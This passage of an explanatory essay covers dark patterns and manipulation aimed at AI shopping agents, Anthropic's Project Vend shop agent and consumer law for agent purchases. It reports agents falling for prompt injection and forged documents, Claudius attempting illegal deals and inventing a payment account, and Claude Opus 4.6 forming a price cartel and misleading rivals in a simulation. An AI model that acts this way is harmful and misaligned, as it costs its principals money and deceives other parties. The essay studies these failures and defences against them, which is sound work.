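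The US Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 restricted late fees and barred card companies from charging for going over the limit unless the customer had agreed to allow such transactions. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet, Mahoney and Stroebel, 2015) compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the Act mostly did not cover. The fee limits reduced what consumers paid to borrow, and people with low credit scores saved the most.

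This result counts against the simplest form of the hidden-fee theory. In the bank-account example, competition returned all the fee income to customers through a cheaper account, so capping the fees should have made the account more expensive. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues found no evidence that card companies raised interest charges to make up for the lost fees, or that they lent less, which suggests that competition had not been returning all the fee income to customers.

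Card holders may also have become less careful. People had been learning from the fees they paid for mistakes, so it's reasonable to infer that the Act removed some of the pressure by lowering those fees. The savings don't show whether behaviour changed. Suppose a customer used to pay a $40 late fee twice a year, $80 in total. If a cap cuts the fee to $25 and the customer starts paying late three times a year, the total falls to $75 even though late payments have risen by 50%.

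How much less careful card holders become when late fees fall depends on why the fees worked. A smaller fee should produce more late payments if card holders weigh it against the trouble of paying on time, but $25 may work nearly as well as $40 if the fee mainly serves as a reminder. Late payers still owe interest and can damage their credit records, so the Act left them with other reasons to be careful. Customers who never agree to over-limit fees don't pay them, so they learn nothing from those fees but also have less need to learn how to avoid them.

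The Act required card statements to show the monthly payment that would clear the balance in three years and the interest this would save. The study found that slightly more people began paying that amount, but it detected no change in total repayments. This result shows how people responded to information and leaves open whether they became careless once mistakes cost them less.

A direct test of whether protection prevents learning would count late payments, rather than fee income, on consumer and small-business cards before and after the Act. It would need to separate experienced card holders from new ones, because people who had paid the old fees for years might keep good habits for a while. If protection does prevent learning, people who got their first card after the Act, and so never learned from the old fees, should pay late more often than earlier beginners did at the same stage,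 after allowing for differences in income and credit history.

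## Experiments with manipulative web pages and AI shopping agents

Online shops design their pages to influence human buyers, and AI agents now read the same pages. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users toward a choice they didn't intend, such as adding an unrequested warranty to the cart. Some dark patterns are illegal in some countries, but they are still common. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that consumer protection agencies found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps they examined in 2024. Several research groups have measured how often AI agents fall for these designs. Their experiments also give some evidence on whether agents lose money because their preferences are inconsistent or for simpler reasons.

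### How a page steers an agent

A web agent is a program that operates a browser for someone. It combines a large language model with software that connects the model to the browser. According to Ersoy and colleagues, these agents generally work in a cycle. The software first records the state of the page, using a screenshot, the page's code, or the simplified outline that browsers produce for screen readers and other assistive tools. It sends this record and the user's request to the model, which outputs the next action, such as clicking or typing. The software carries out the action, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished.

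The page's designer therefore writes much of what the model reads before each decision. A preselected box for express delivery costs the principal money unless the agent notices and clears it. A false countdown reaches the model in the same message as the price and the product description, and the model may trust all three equally. If a shop reveals a charge only at checkout, an agent that compares prices on the search page will leave that charge out of the comparison. A shop can also make a subscription much harder to cancel than to start, and an agent trying to finish its task may take the easier option.

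### Six agents on four test websites

Ersoy and colleagues built four websites (a shop, a health portal, a streaming service and a news site) with 14 dark patterns that they could switch on and off. They tested four commercial agents (Skyvern, BrowserUse, DoBrowser and Agent-E) and two academic ones (WebArena and VisualWebArena). In the main test, all six used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agents first attempted 32 tasks on pages without dark patterns, such as buying the best-reviewed water bottle. They then attempted 88 combinations of a task and a single dark pattern, three times each. Software logged every action, and the researchers checked whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had fallen for the pattern, for example by paying for an unwanted warranty.

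The agents fell for the pattern 41% of the time on average, ranging from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern. Obstruction, which makes an action harder than it needs to be, worked 52% of the time. Social engineering, which includes pressure and persuasion, worked 48% of the time, and sneaking, which hides or delays important information, worked 34% of the time.

The agents that seldom fell for dark patterns were mostly bad at the tasks. Agent-E avoided the pattern but failed the task in 66% of its runs, and it avoided the pattern and completed the task in only 22%. Skyvern did both in 16%. The researchers watched 50 randomly chosen recordings in which one of the three weakest agents had avoided the pattern and failed the task. In most of them, the agent had got stuck or failed at an earlier step, before it could fall for the pattern.

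Three of the agents also ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They fell for 51% of patterns on average with GPT-4o, 54% with Claude and 66% with Gemini. The software around the model mattered at least as much, since GPT-4o produced both the highest rate (in Skyvern) and the lowest (in Agent-E). With screenshots enabled, two of three agents fell for more patterns and all three completed fewer tasks.

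Some dark patterns worked only in combination. BrowserUse ignored an advertisement asking for political donations when it was the only dark pattern on a news page, but clicked the donation button when the researchers added three pop-ups. The agent had been opening several pop-ups at once and clicking on things behind them without closing them, which a human visitor usually can't do.

### A comparison with people

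Unlike the first study, *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) compared agents with people, and it used a much larger set of 700 tasks. AI models generated the websites and dark patterns for 600 of them, and human checkers rejected almost 70% of the candidates. Each generated task had a control page without the dark pattern. The other 100 tasks used archived copies of real websites.

The researchers measured how often an agent reached the user's goal and how often the dark pattern took effect. Both can happen in one attempt, for example when an agent buys the right bouquet along with a vase that the shop added. Six combinations of model and software attempted each task ten times, with a limit of 15 steps. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3.

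On the control pages, every agent completed at least 98% of the tasks. On the pages with dark patterns, the agents completed 20% to 37%, and the patterns took effect in 60% to 79% of attempts. The researchers also tested 200 people on the same interface without warning them about dark patterns. They completed 81% of the generated tasks, and the patterns took effect 31% of the time. On the real websites, the patterns took effect in 55% to 71% of the agents' attempts and 33% of the people's.

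| Dark pattern in the generated tasks | Took effect on agents (lowest to highest) | Took effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking: items or costs added without consent | 50–86% | 55% |
| Urgency: countdowns and low-stock messages | 50–88% | 23% |
| Misdirection: misleading wording or layout | 47–66% | 23% |
| Social proof: claims about other buyers | 60–94% | 18% |
| Obstruction: barriers to cancelling or comparing | 86–100% | 44% |
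| Forced action: unnecessary sign-ups and similar demands | 46–72% | 34% |

People were about as bad as the agents at noticing items sneaked into the cart. They were much better than the agents at ignoring claims about what other buyers were doing, perhaps because they had seen so many such claims before.

These percentages measure how often a page steered an agent, and steering doesn't always cost money. In one task, two air fryers both cost $882.90, and the agent chose the one the shop advertised as reduced from $1,669.99. Its reasoning was poor, but it paid no more than it would have for the other.

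The first study's average of 41% is lower than DECEPTICON's rates of around 70% partly because the first study included weak agents. BrowserUse and Skyvern, which were good at ordinary tasks, fell for 69% and 72% of the patterns in that study. But DoBrowser was about as good at those tasks and fell for only 46%, so competence doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Why stronger models fell more often

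Cuvin and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of openly available models, and found that dark patterns worked more often on larger models. From the smallest, with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to the largest, with 72 billion, task completion rose from 12% to 39%, while the rate at which dark patterns took effect rose from about 40% to 74%. More reasoning didn't help either. When the researchers raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from 256 tokens (short pieces of text) to 16,384, the rate rose from about 38% to 71%. For o3, it stayed between 67% and 70% at every level of reasoning effort.

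This is partly because weak models fail before the trap can work, as Agent-E often did. The smallest Qwen model neither reached the user's goal nor fell for the pattern in at least 44% of its attempts. The largest model's rates of reaching the goal and falling for the pattern add up to 112%, so it must have done both in at least 12% of its attempts.

Gemini's results suggest that extra reasoning can also do harm. Between 2,048 and 16,384 reasoning tokens, its completion rate dropped from 38% to 27%, while the patterns' success rate rose from 58% to 71%. In one task, a pop-up urged the agent to buy a particular air fryer before it was gone. With 256 tokens, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different air fryer. With 16,384 tokens, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the promotion might be a sign of a worthwhile product and bought the promoted air fryer.

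Developers therefore can't assume a model that does better on ordinary web tasks will also be safer on manipulative pages. If the model gets much better at reaching the checkout but only slightly better at checking what is in the cart, its principal could lose more money than before.

### Fake credentials and first offers

Stronger models did better against lies in a seller's description. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. Some businesses claimed awards they hadn't won, invented customer reviews or warned that their rivals would give people food poisoning. Others used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the agent in text it should treat only as information.

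Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of it, although one form of prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and prompt injection often redirected all of their payments to the business that used it. Fake credentials and invented reviews worked especially well on the two small models. A marketplace that verified credentials could stop some of these false claims before any agent read them.

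Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and third offers rarely succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation best, but it was one of two models that took the first offer every time in some conditions. The principal loses nothing when an agent accepts the first of several equally good offers. But if agents reliably do so, a business can win customers by answering faster than its rivals instead of charging less, without lying to anyone. This weakens the protection that the naive saver got from competing traders, because an agent that accepts the first offer doesn't benefit from a better one that arrives later.

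### Tests of newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are now at least a year old. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test with 2026 models. It used nine simulated marketplaces covering lodging, groceries, freelance work and other trades. Each of the 52 requests had one best product, such as the cheapest laptop that met certain requirements. The agents shopped in a neutral version of each marketplace and in one that promoted other products. The promotional version used eight methods, including sponsored listings, biased rankings, preselected extras and prices that appeared in full only on the product page. Unlike many dark patterns, these methods involved no false statements.

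Agents from five model families bought the best product 79% of the time in the neutral version and 17% of the time in the promotional one. With low reasoning effort, the strongest of the five, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026), fell from 91% to 54%.

The researchers studied the causes in more detail in the general store, where more capable models were more resistant. With all eight methods switched on, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the best product, while GPT-5.5 bought it 12% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 52%. GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Sol used low reasoning effort in these tests, and high effort raised Sol's rate to 90%. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), which tests personal agents on platforms with interests of their own, also found larger models more faithful to their users and contrasts this with DECEPTICON's result.

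The most effective methods also differed. For GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort, sponsored listings alone cut the rate of best purchases from 100% to 63%, and biased rankings cut it to 75%. Messages about low stock or popularity, which were very effective in DECEPTICON, cut it only to 98%. Newer models may have learned to discount such messages, but differences between the tests could also explain the result. CAVEAT's messages were true, and its requests gave the agent exact criteria to check. In DECEPTICON, an agent told to buy "the best" air fryer had little information to judge by except the shop's own promotion.

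DECEPTICON's 70% is thus probably out of date for the strongest models, although only rerunning the same tasks would give the current figure. Agents can still do far worse on manipulative pages than on honest ones. Li and colleagues also built a store with 2,112 products for each request, spread over 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort found the best product in 90% of attempts when the store was neutral, but in none of 50 attempts when the store promoted other products. In all 50, it chose a product from the first page.

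### Warnings, guardrails and checks before buying

A developer can warn the agent about dark patterns. In a small test with two tasks, Ersoy and colleagues added increasingly detailed warnings to the agents' instructions. When the warning named the dark pattern and explained how to avoid it, the agents still fell for it 43% of the time. In DECEPTICON's larger test, definitions and examples of dark patterns cut the patterns' average success rate across four models from 75% to 63%.

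Cuvin and colleagues also tested a guardrail, a second model that inspects the page and labels the type of dark pattern for the agent. This cut the rate to 46% and raised task completion from 23% to 58%. But the test assumed that the second model always labeled the dark pattern correctly. In a separate check, real models detected the dark pattern at least once in only 63% to 73% of tasks, so a guardrail in actual use would protect agents less well.

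The guardrail's instruction to avoid any product with a countdown or an unverified testimonial and pick another would also lead to some bad purchases outside the test. It works when the promoted product is always the wrong choice, but in a real shop the best product may have a countdown too.

Some failures had little to do with whether the agent noticed the deception. One agent correctly recognised that a consent question containing a double negative was deceptive, and worked out that opposing "not allowing" meant allowing. It then answered yes, which gave the permission it was trying to refuse.

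Li and colleagues got better results by changing the agent's procedure. Their software makes the model write a fixed list of the user's requirements before it starts browsing. It also gives the model a tool to call before buying, which prompts it for evidence that the search was thorough and that no missing fact could change the choice. In the general store, GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model related to Sol, made the best purchase 12% of the time without the software and 67% with it. Written instructions to behave the same way raised the rate only to 30%, although the agent worked nearly as long. In the store with 2,112 products, the software raised Sol's rate from zero to 80%.

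The agent took 2.6 times as long as before, and its gains depend on a capable model. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model that a user might run at home, reached only 4% with the same software, and 23% after the researchers trained it to follow the procedure. *Don't Click That* (2026) also proposes training web agents to resist deceptive interfaces.

### Inattention, deception or inconsistent preferences

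None of these experiments ran a money pump, and most of the failures don't require inconsistent preferences. An agent that pays for a preselected extra has usually overlooked it, and one that believes a fake award has been deceived. The agent that mishandled the double negative reasoned incorrectly, but its preference never changed.

Sponsored listings are harder to classify. When Li and colleagues left one inferior product in its normal place, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 attempts and never bought it. When they moved it to a sponsored slot near the top, at the same price, agents looked at it every time and bought it 48 times. The researchers' explanation is that the agents stopped searching once they had seen a few acceptable products. If so, the agents chose differently because they were comparing different sets of products, rather than because their preferences had changed.

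The result that looks most like inconsistency is an effect of word order. In the large store, the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a product that was best on two qualities, such as a laptop with low weight and long battery life, and varied which quality they mentioned first. The agent never found the product that was best on both. Among the products it inspected, it bought the one that was best on the first-mentioned quality in 45 of 50 attempts with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. An agent with settled preferences about weight and battery life wouldn't do this. But people often mention what matters most to them first, so the agent may have been guessing at its principal's priorities. A seller would also struggle to exploit the effect directly, because the principal writes the request.

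Results from the software that improved Sol's shopping give a rough idea of how much an agent would gain from being more consistent. The software has a fixed list of requirements, which resembles a stable set of preferences, and a checking tool, which addresses inattention. In the large store, the list alone raised the rate of best purchases from zero to 7%, while the checking tool alone raised it to 67%. The exact figures are imprecise because there were only five tasks, but the difference is large. Developers whose agents lose money on pages like these have more reason to make them check their purchases than to make their preferences consistent.

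## An AI shopkeeper that customers talked into losses

In March 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Unlike the agents in the experiments above, which were buyers on test websites, this one sold real goods to real customers. Many of them tried to trick it, and the two companies spent months trying to stop it from losing money.

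Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first phase, which ran from 13 March to 17 April according to *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and messaged its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack. It could also search the web and keep notes. It needed the notes because the model couldn't process the shop's full history at once.

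Claudius looked for products online, but it couldn't spend money by itself, so people placed the orders. Vedomosti reports that this precaution proved justified, because the agent tried several times to make deals that are illegal in the US. Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler. Claudius could, however, cut a price or grant a discount without asking anyone, and the fridge had no lock.

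### Discounts, free goods and metal cubes

Employees asked for discounts over Slack, and Claudius gave them many discount codes. It then let many other people use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube, a small and very heavy novelty. The cubes had become popular after one employee asked for one as a joke. Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and quoted prices without research, so it sold them at a loss. According to Vedomosti, its inventory system gave it no way to look up what an item had cost.

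Some customers lied. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests Claude, says a colleague got $200 out of Claudius by claiming that it had already promised a discount. An agent that relies on its own notes is vulnerable to this lie because a missing note doesn't prove that it never made the promise.

Claudius also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. With nearly every sale discounted, an item that cost the shop $3 had to be listed at about $4 to break even. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

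None of these losses required circular preferences. The $200 trick was deception, and Claudius sold the cubes at a loss because it didn't know what they had cost. Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave discounts so readily because its training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to do what people asked. The return of the discount codes looks more like the naive saver's problem, in which an agent makes a plan and later undoes it, although poor memory could explain it just as well.

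Claudius also lost money through mistakes that no customer talked it into. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

Anthropic's chart shows that the shop's net value fell over the month, most sharply when Claudius bought the metal cubes. AI CERTs puts the total fall at roughly 20% in four weeks, but this figure is uncertain because AI CERTs was not involved in the experiment.

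### The second phase

Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes what the two companies changed. They moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and rewrote its instructions. The inventory system now showed what Claudius had paid for each item. They also gave it software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links that let it collect the money before ordering. A person still had to approve its purchases.

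They also required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic counts this procedure among the most effective changes and compares it to the checklists that keep employees from repeating known mistakes.

The supervising agent, which the staff named Seymour Cash, was less successful. As the shop's chief executive, it set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Anthropic had been worried about discounts and giveaways, and after Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop money just as discounts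 had.

Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. The two sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic changed their instructions. In one message about sales, Seymour Cash miscalculated the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 by about $64. Graham presented the supervisor to CBS News as a solution to the scams, but Anthropic later concluded that the shop may have started to make money despite it. A second new agent, which designed and ordered custom clothing, worked better, partly because it had a separate job and left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink.

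By the end of 2025 the business had shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and weekly losses had become rare. Claudius did well with customers who dealt with it honestly, but it was still easy to manipulate and still couldn't reliably make a profit even on the most popular products.

An engineer once asked the AI shopkeeper to lock in a price for a large amount of onions to be bought in January. Seymour Cash, the agent that was supposed to catch bad deals, drafted terms that set the price at $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds. If the market price rose above that, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it fell, the engineer would pay the shop. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures.

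In another case, Claudius held a vote on a name for the chief executive. An employee said, without evidence, that everyone in their part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius accepted the claim and announced that Mihir himself was now the chief executive. Anthropic had to step in and give the job back to Seymour Cash.

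### Forged documents in a newsroom

Anthropic's employees grew tired of testing Claudius, so the company let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* try. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313* says the newsroom machine was installed in mid-November 2025. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, a summary of the newspaper's account, reports that Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase. Within days, the reporters had persuaded it to declare an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All" and cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, then gave them all away.

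The $80 limit couldn't prevent most of this because it applied to each purchase, not to total spending, and didn't restrict how low Claudius could set its prices. A PlayStation 5 costs several times $80, so either a person approved that order or nobody enforced the limit. The starting balance didn't cap the losses either, since Slashdot reports that the business ended more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper's own headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars.

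Anthropic then added a second agent, Seymour Cash. The reporters staged a boardroom coup with forged company documents, which both agents accepted as genuine. A second agent offers little protection against a forgery if it sees only the same file and can't check it another way. A human manager could have called a member of the board. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that the team ended the trial after three weeks.

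A later agent from Andon Labs did better on a similar test. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tried to manipulate Vendo, an agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that told it to treat a request as officially approved. It may have rejected the letter because it objected to the goods, not because it recognised the forgery. Vendo also lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ended up ordering everything the night before the conference.

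Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that Anthropic's own machine now runs so well that he doubts humans could do much better. He gave no figures, and his company has an interest in the claim. Andon Labs has since opened an AI-run shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden, which Petersson says are harder to run than a vending machine.

### Better procedures or a better model

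Anthropic changed the model, instructions, tools and procedures over the same months, without a clean break between phases, so the shop's results can't show how much each change contributed. Custom products also brought in new profits, and some tungsten cubes became profitable after Andon Labs bought a laser engraver. Employees stopped pressing Claudius for deals, which would have reduced its losses even if nothing else had changed.

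The case for the procedures is that they address particular losses. An agent that can see what a cube cost is less likely to sell it below cost by accident, and one that collects payment first can't lose money on an unpaid order. The shopping tests by Li and colleagues also support this explanation, because a checking procedure greatly improved an agent's purchases without changing the model.

Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, provides evidence that stronger models helped. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, the company's founders say they give every model the same simple software so that the results depend mainly on the model. Early models often failed before the simulated year ended. One of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decided to close the business and then tried to report the $2 daily fee for its location to the FBI as cybercrime. Newer models last the full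 year. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average across five runs of the test's second version.

That version includes dishonest suppliers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse largely because it trusted them. It once paid a supplier that turned out to be out of business, and it bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. But simulated suppliers may be easier to handle than a newsroom of reporters looking for new ways to trick the agent.

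The procedures and the stronger models probably both helped. The procedures may also have worked better with stronger models, as the checking software did in those shopping tests. The two changes were not enough in the newsroom, where the second version of the shop still accepted forged documents.

Better models may also exploit others more. When Claude Opus 4.6 competed with other agents in the simulation, it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and sold snacks at a considerable markup to rivals that badly needed stock. A shopkeeper like Claudius would fare worse in a market full of such agents than it did with Anthropic's employees.

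### Who paid and who noticed

The AI Incident Database lists *The Wall Street Journal* and Andon Labs as the parties harmed by the newsroom trial. Anthropic's reports don't identify who funded the office shop's balance. The losses led to improvements because people at Anthropic and Andon Labs studied them and changed the agent's model, tools and instructions. The losses didn't change the agent directly. Claudius often repeated its mistakes, and Anthropic didn't train a model specifically to run a shop.

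Those people had unusually good information. Most of the exploiters were Anthropic employees who made their requests over the company's Slack and had no reason to hide what they had done. Colleagues sometimes stepped in before a bad deal went through, as with the onions. A professional fraudster would keep a successful trick secret, so a developer might see only a falling balance.

Some losses don't show up as a falling balance. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people notice when a weaker agent gets them a worse deal. In December 2025, Claude agents traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then negotiated without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two versions, every agent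 used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. One buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 for the same bike when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference.

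The employees then rated the results without knowing which model had represented them. Fairness ratings, on a seven-point scale with 4 in the middle, averaged 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Opus users were slightly more satisfied with their deals, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

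With only 28 people, the comparison could have missed a modest preference for Opus. The fairness scores may also hide some dissatisfaction. The scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If those parties were the buyer and the seller, deals unfair to Haiku buyers and deals unfair to Haiku sellers would cancel out in the average. However, the employees could compare their results across all four markets, which ordinary customers can't do. The bike's owner would normally have seen only the $38 sale.

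## Consumer law when an AI agent makes the purchase

The employees in Project Deal were trading with colleagues, but a shop that sells to the public has legal duties to its customers, some of which let a customer undo a bad purchase. Legislators wrote most of these rules for people who read the shop's page and press the "buy" button themselves.

Suppose someone tells an AI agent to buy a coffee machine for $100 or less. The agent finds a suitable one for $100. It also finds a $180 machine that the shop advertises as reduced from $320, with a fake countdown that shows four minutes left but restarts for every visitor. The agent decides that the discount justifies going over budget and buys the $180 machine. It also overlooks a pre-ticked box that signs the buyer up for coffee deliveries at $25 a month.

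The buyer has spent $80 too much and owes another $25 every month. To get the money back, they could argue that the order never bound them, use a right to cancel, or show that the shop broke the law. How well each works depends on where they live.

### A binding order in the United States

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does, a definition that covers both the shopping agent and the shop's automated checkout. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it or saw the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 stops courts from rejecting a contract just because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

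The buyer could argue that the $180 purchase isn't attributable to them because they set a $100 limit. This would probably fail, because US law generally treats a program as a tool of the person using it, and the shop had no way to know about the limit. The argument would be stronger if the buyer's agent had mentioned the limit in a chat with the shop's own agent, and the shop's agent had sold it the $180 machine anyway.

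Section 10 of UETA lets a customer cancel the effect of a mistaken order if the shop's system offered no opportunity to prevent or fix the error. A typical error is typing 11 instead of 1. The customer must also report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods and not have benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms and conditions.

The section helps the coffee-machine buyer very little because it covers an error made by the individual, and here the agent made the error. A court might treat the agent's error as the buyer's own, but most shops show customers a summary of the order before they pay. That page gave the agent a chance to correct the order, even though the buyer never saw it.

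The buyer could also ask a court to cancel the contract because a false statement led to it. If a seller lies to an employee who is buying for a company, the company can usually get out of the deal. Courts would have to decide whether a person can do the same when a seller lies to their software.

### Whether a shop can deceive software

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices. The FTC treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The countdown probably meets this test, because human visitors see it too. The FTC wouldn't need to prove that the countdown misled this buyer or anyone else.

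A trick that only agents can see is a harder case. A shop could detect AI agents and show the countdown only to them, or hide a sentence in the page's code claiming that the $100 machine is unsafe. The FTC could argue that the shop misled the buyer through the agent. The shop could reply that the law protects consumers and that no consumer saw the statement. The FTC's argument seems stronger, since the lie harms the buyer whether the buyer or the agent reads it, but the text of the Act doesn't settle the question.

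The ban on unfair practices avoids this problem, because a practice can be unfair without deceiving anyone. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. A small loss can count as substantial injury if many people suffer it. However, the shop could argue that the buyer could have avoided the loss by telling the agent to ask before paying. This defence gets stronger as such controls become more common, even though many people use an agent to avoid approving every purchase.

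The buyer might not get the $80 back even if the FTC wins its case. Individuals can't sue under section 5, although many state consumer laws let them sue over similar conduct. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ruled that the FTC couldn't get refunds from federal courts under the provision it had often used to do so.

The subscription is easier to challenge. Under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, an online seller must disclose the terms of an automatically renewing subscription, get the customer's express informed consent before charging for it, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. A pre-ticked box that no person saw is poor evidence of informed consent. The FTC can seek refunds when a seller breaks these rules.

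### The shop's agent and the buyer's agent in the UK

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published guidance for businesses on 9 March 2026, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. A business is responsible for its AI agent's actions just as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers. The CMA advises businesses to test agents before using them, have people check their decisions regularly and fix problems quickly.

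The shop therefore couldn't blame the software if its own marketing agent invented the countdown. The guidance also requires businesses to tell customers they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions. It doesn't explain what a shop owes to an agent that a customer sends to its website.

One of the CMA's examples is close, though. In it, a deal comparison service's AI agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The CMA says that the results should match the customer's criteria and that the service should disclose how it ranks them, how much of the market it has searched and any links with suppliers. By this standard, a company that supplies a shopping agent has its own duties to the user. Choosing a $180 machine for someone who asked to spend no more than $100 would clearly fail that standard, and the buyer might have a complaint against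 the agent's supplier as well as the shop. A buyer who assembled the agent from free software might be able to complain only to the shop.

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lists practices that are illegal in all circumstances, including falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon in order to rush customers into a decision. A false countdown is therefore illegal whether or not software can be deceived. The legality of unlisted tricks usually depends on how the average consumer would react, so the legality of a trick that targets only agents is as uncertain in the UK as in the US.

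The Act also lets the CMA fine businesses without going to court. Its rules on subscriptions cover reminders, cooling-off periods and easier cancellation, but the government planned to bring them in no earlier than autumn 2026. The coffee-machine buyer would get more immediate help from regulations of 2013 that let customers cancel most online purchases. The UK based these regulations on an EU directive and kept them after Brexit.

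### Fourteen days to withdraw

In the EU, someone who buys goods online can usually withdraw from the purchase within 14 days of receiving them, without giving a reason. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge. The buyer normally pays to send the goods back, and may have to pay for any loss of value if they used the goods more than they needed to test them. If the seller never told the buyer about the right to withdraw, the buyer has up to 12 more months to do so.

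Withdrawing from the main purchase also ends linked contracts, which should include the coffee subscription. Even if the buyer keeps the machine, EU law lets them reclaim extra payments the seller added through a pre-ticked box. A 2023 directive requires sellers to provide an online withdrawal function, so an agent could presumably handle the cancellation too.

Withdrawal rights suit naive agents unusually well because the buyer doesn't have to find out why the agent bought the wrong coffee machine. The right is the same whether a countdown misled the agent, the agent misread the request, or the agent had inconsistent preferences and nobody lied to it. But a person or another program has to notice the problem in time, and returns cost money. If a return costs $12, an agent that keeps changing its mind will lose $12 each time, much as the naive saver lost a little to transaction costs on every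 trade.

### A law for human buyers

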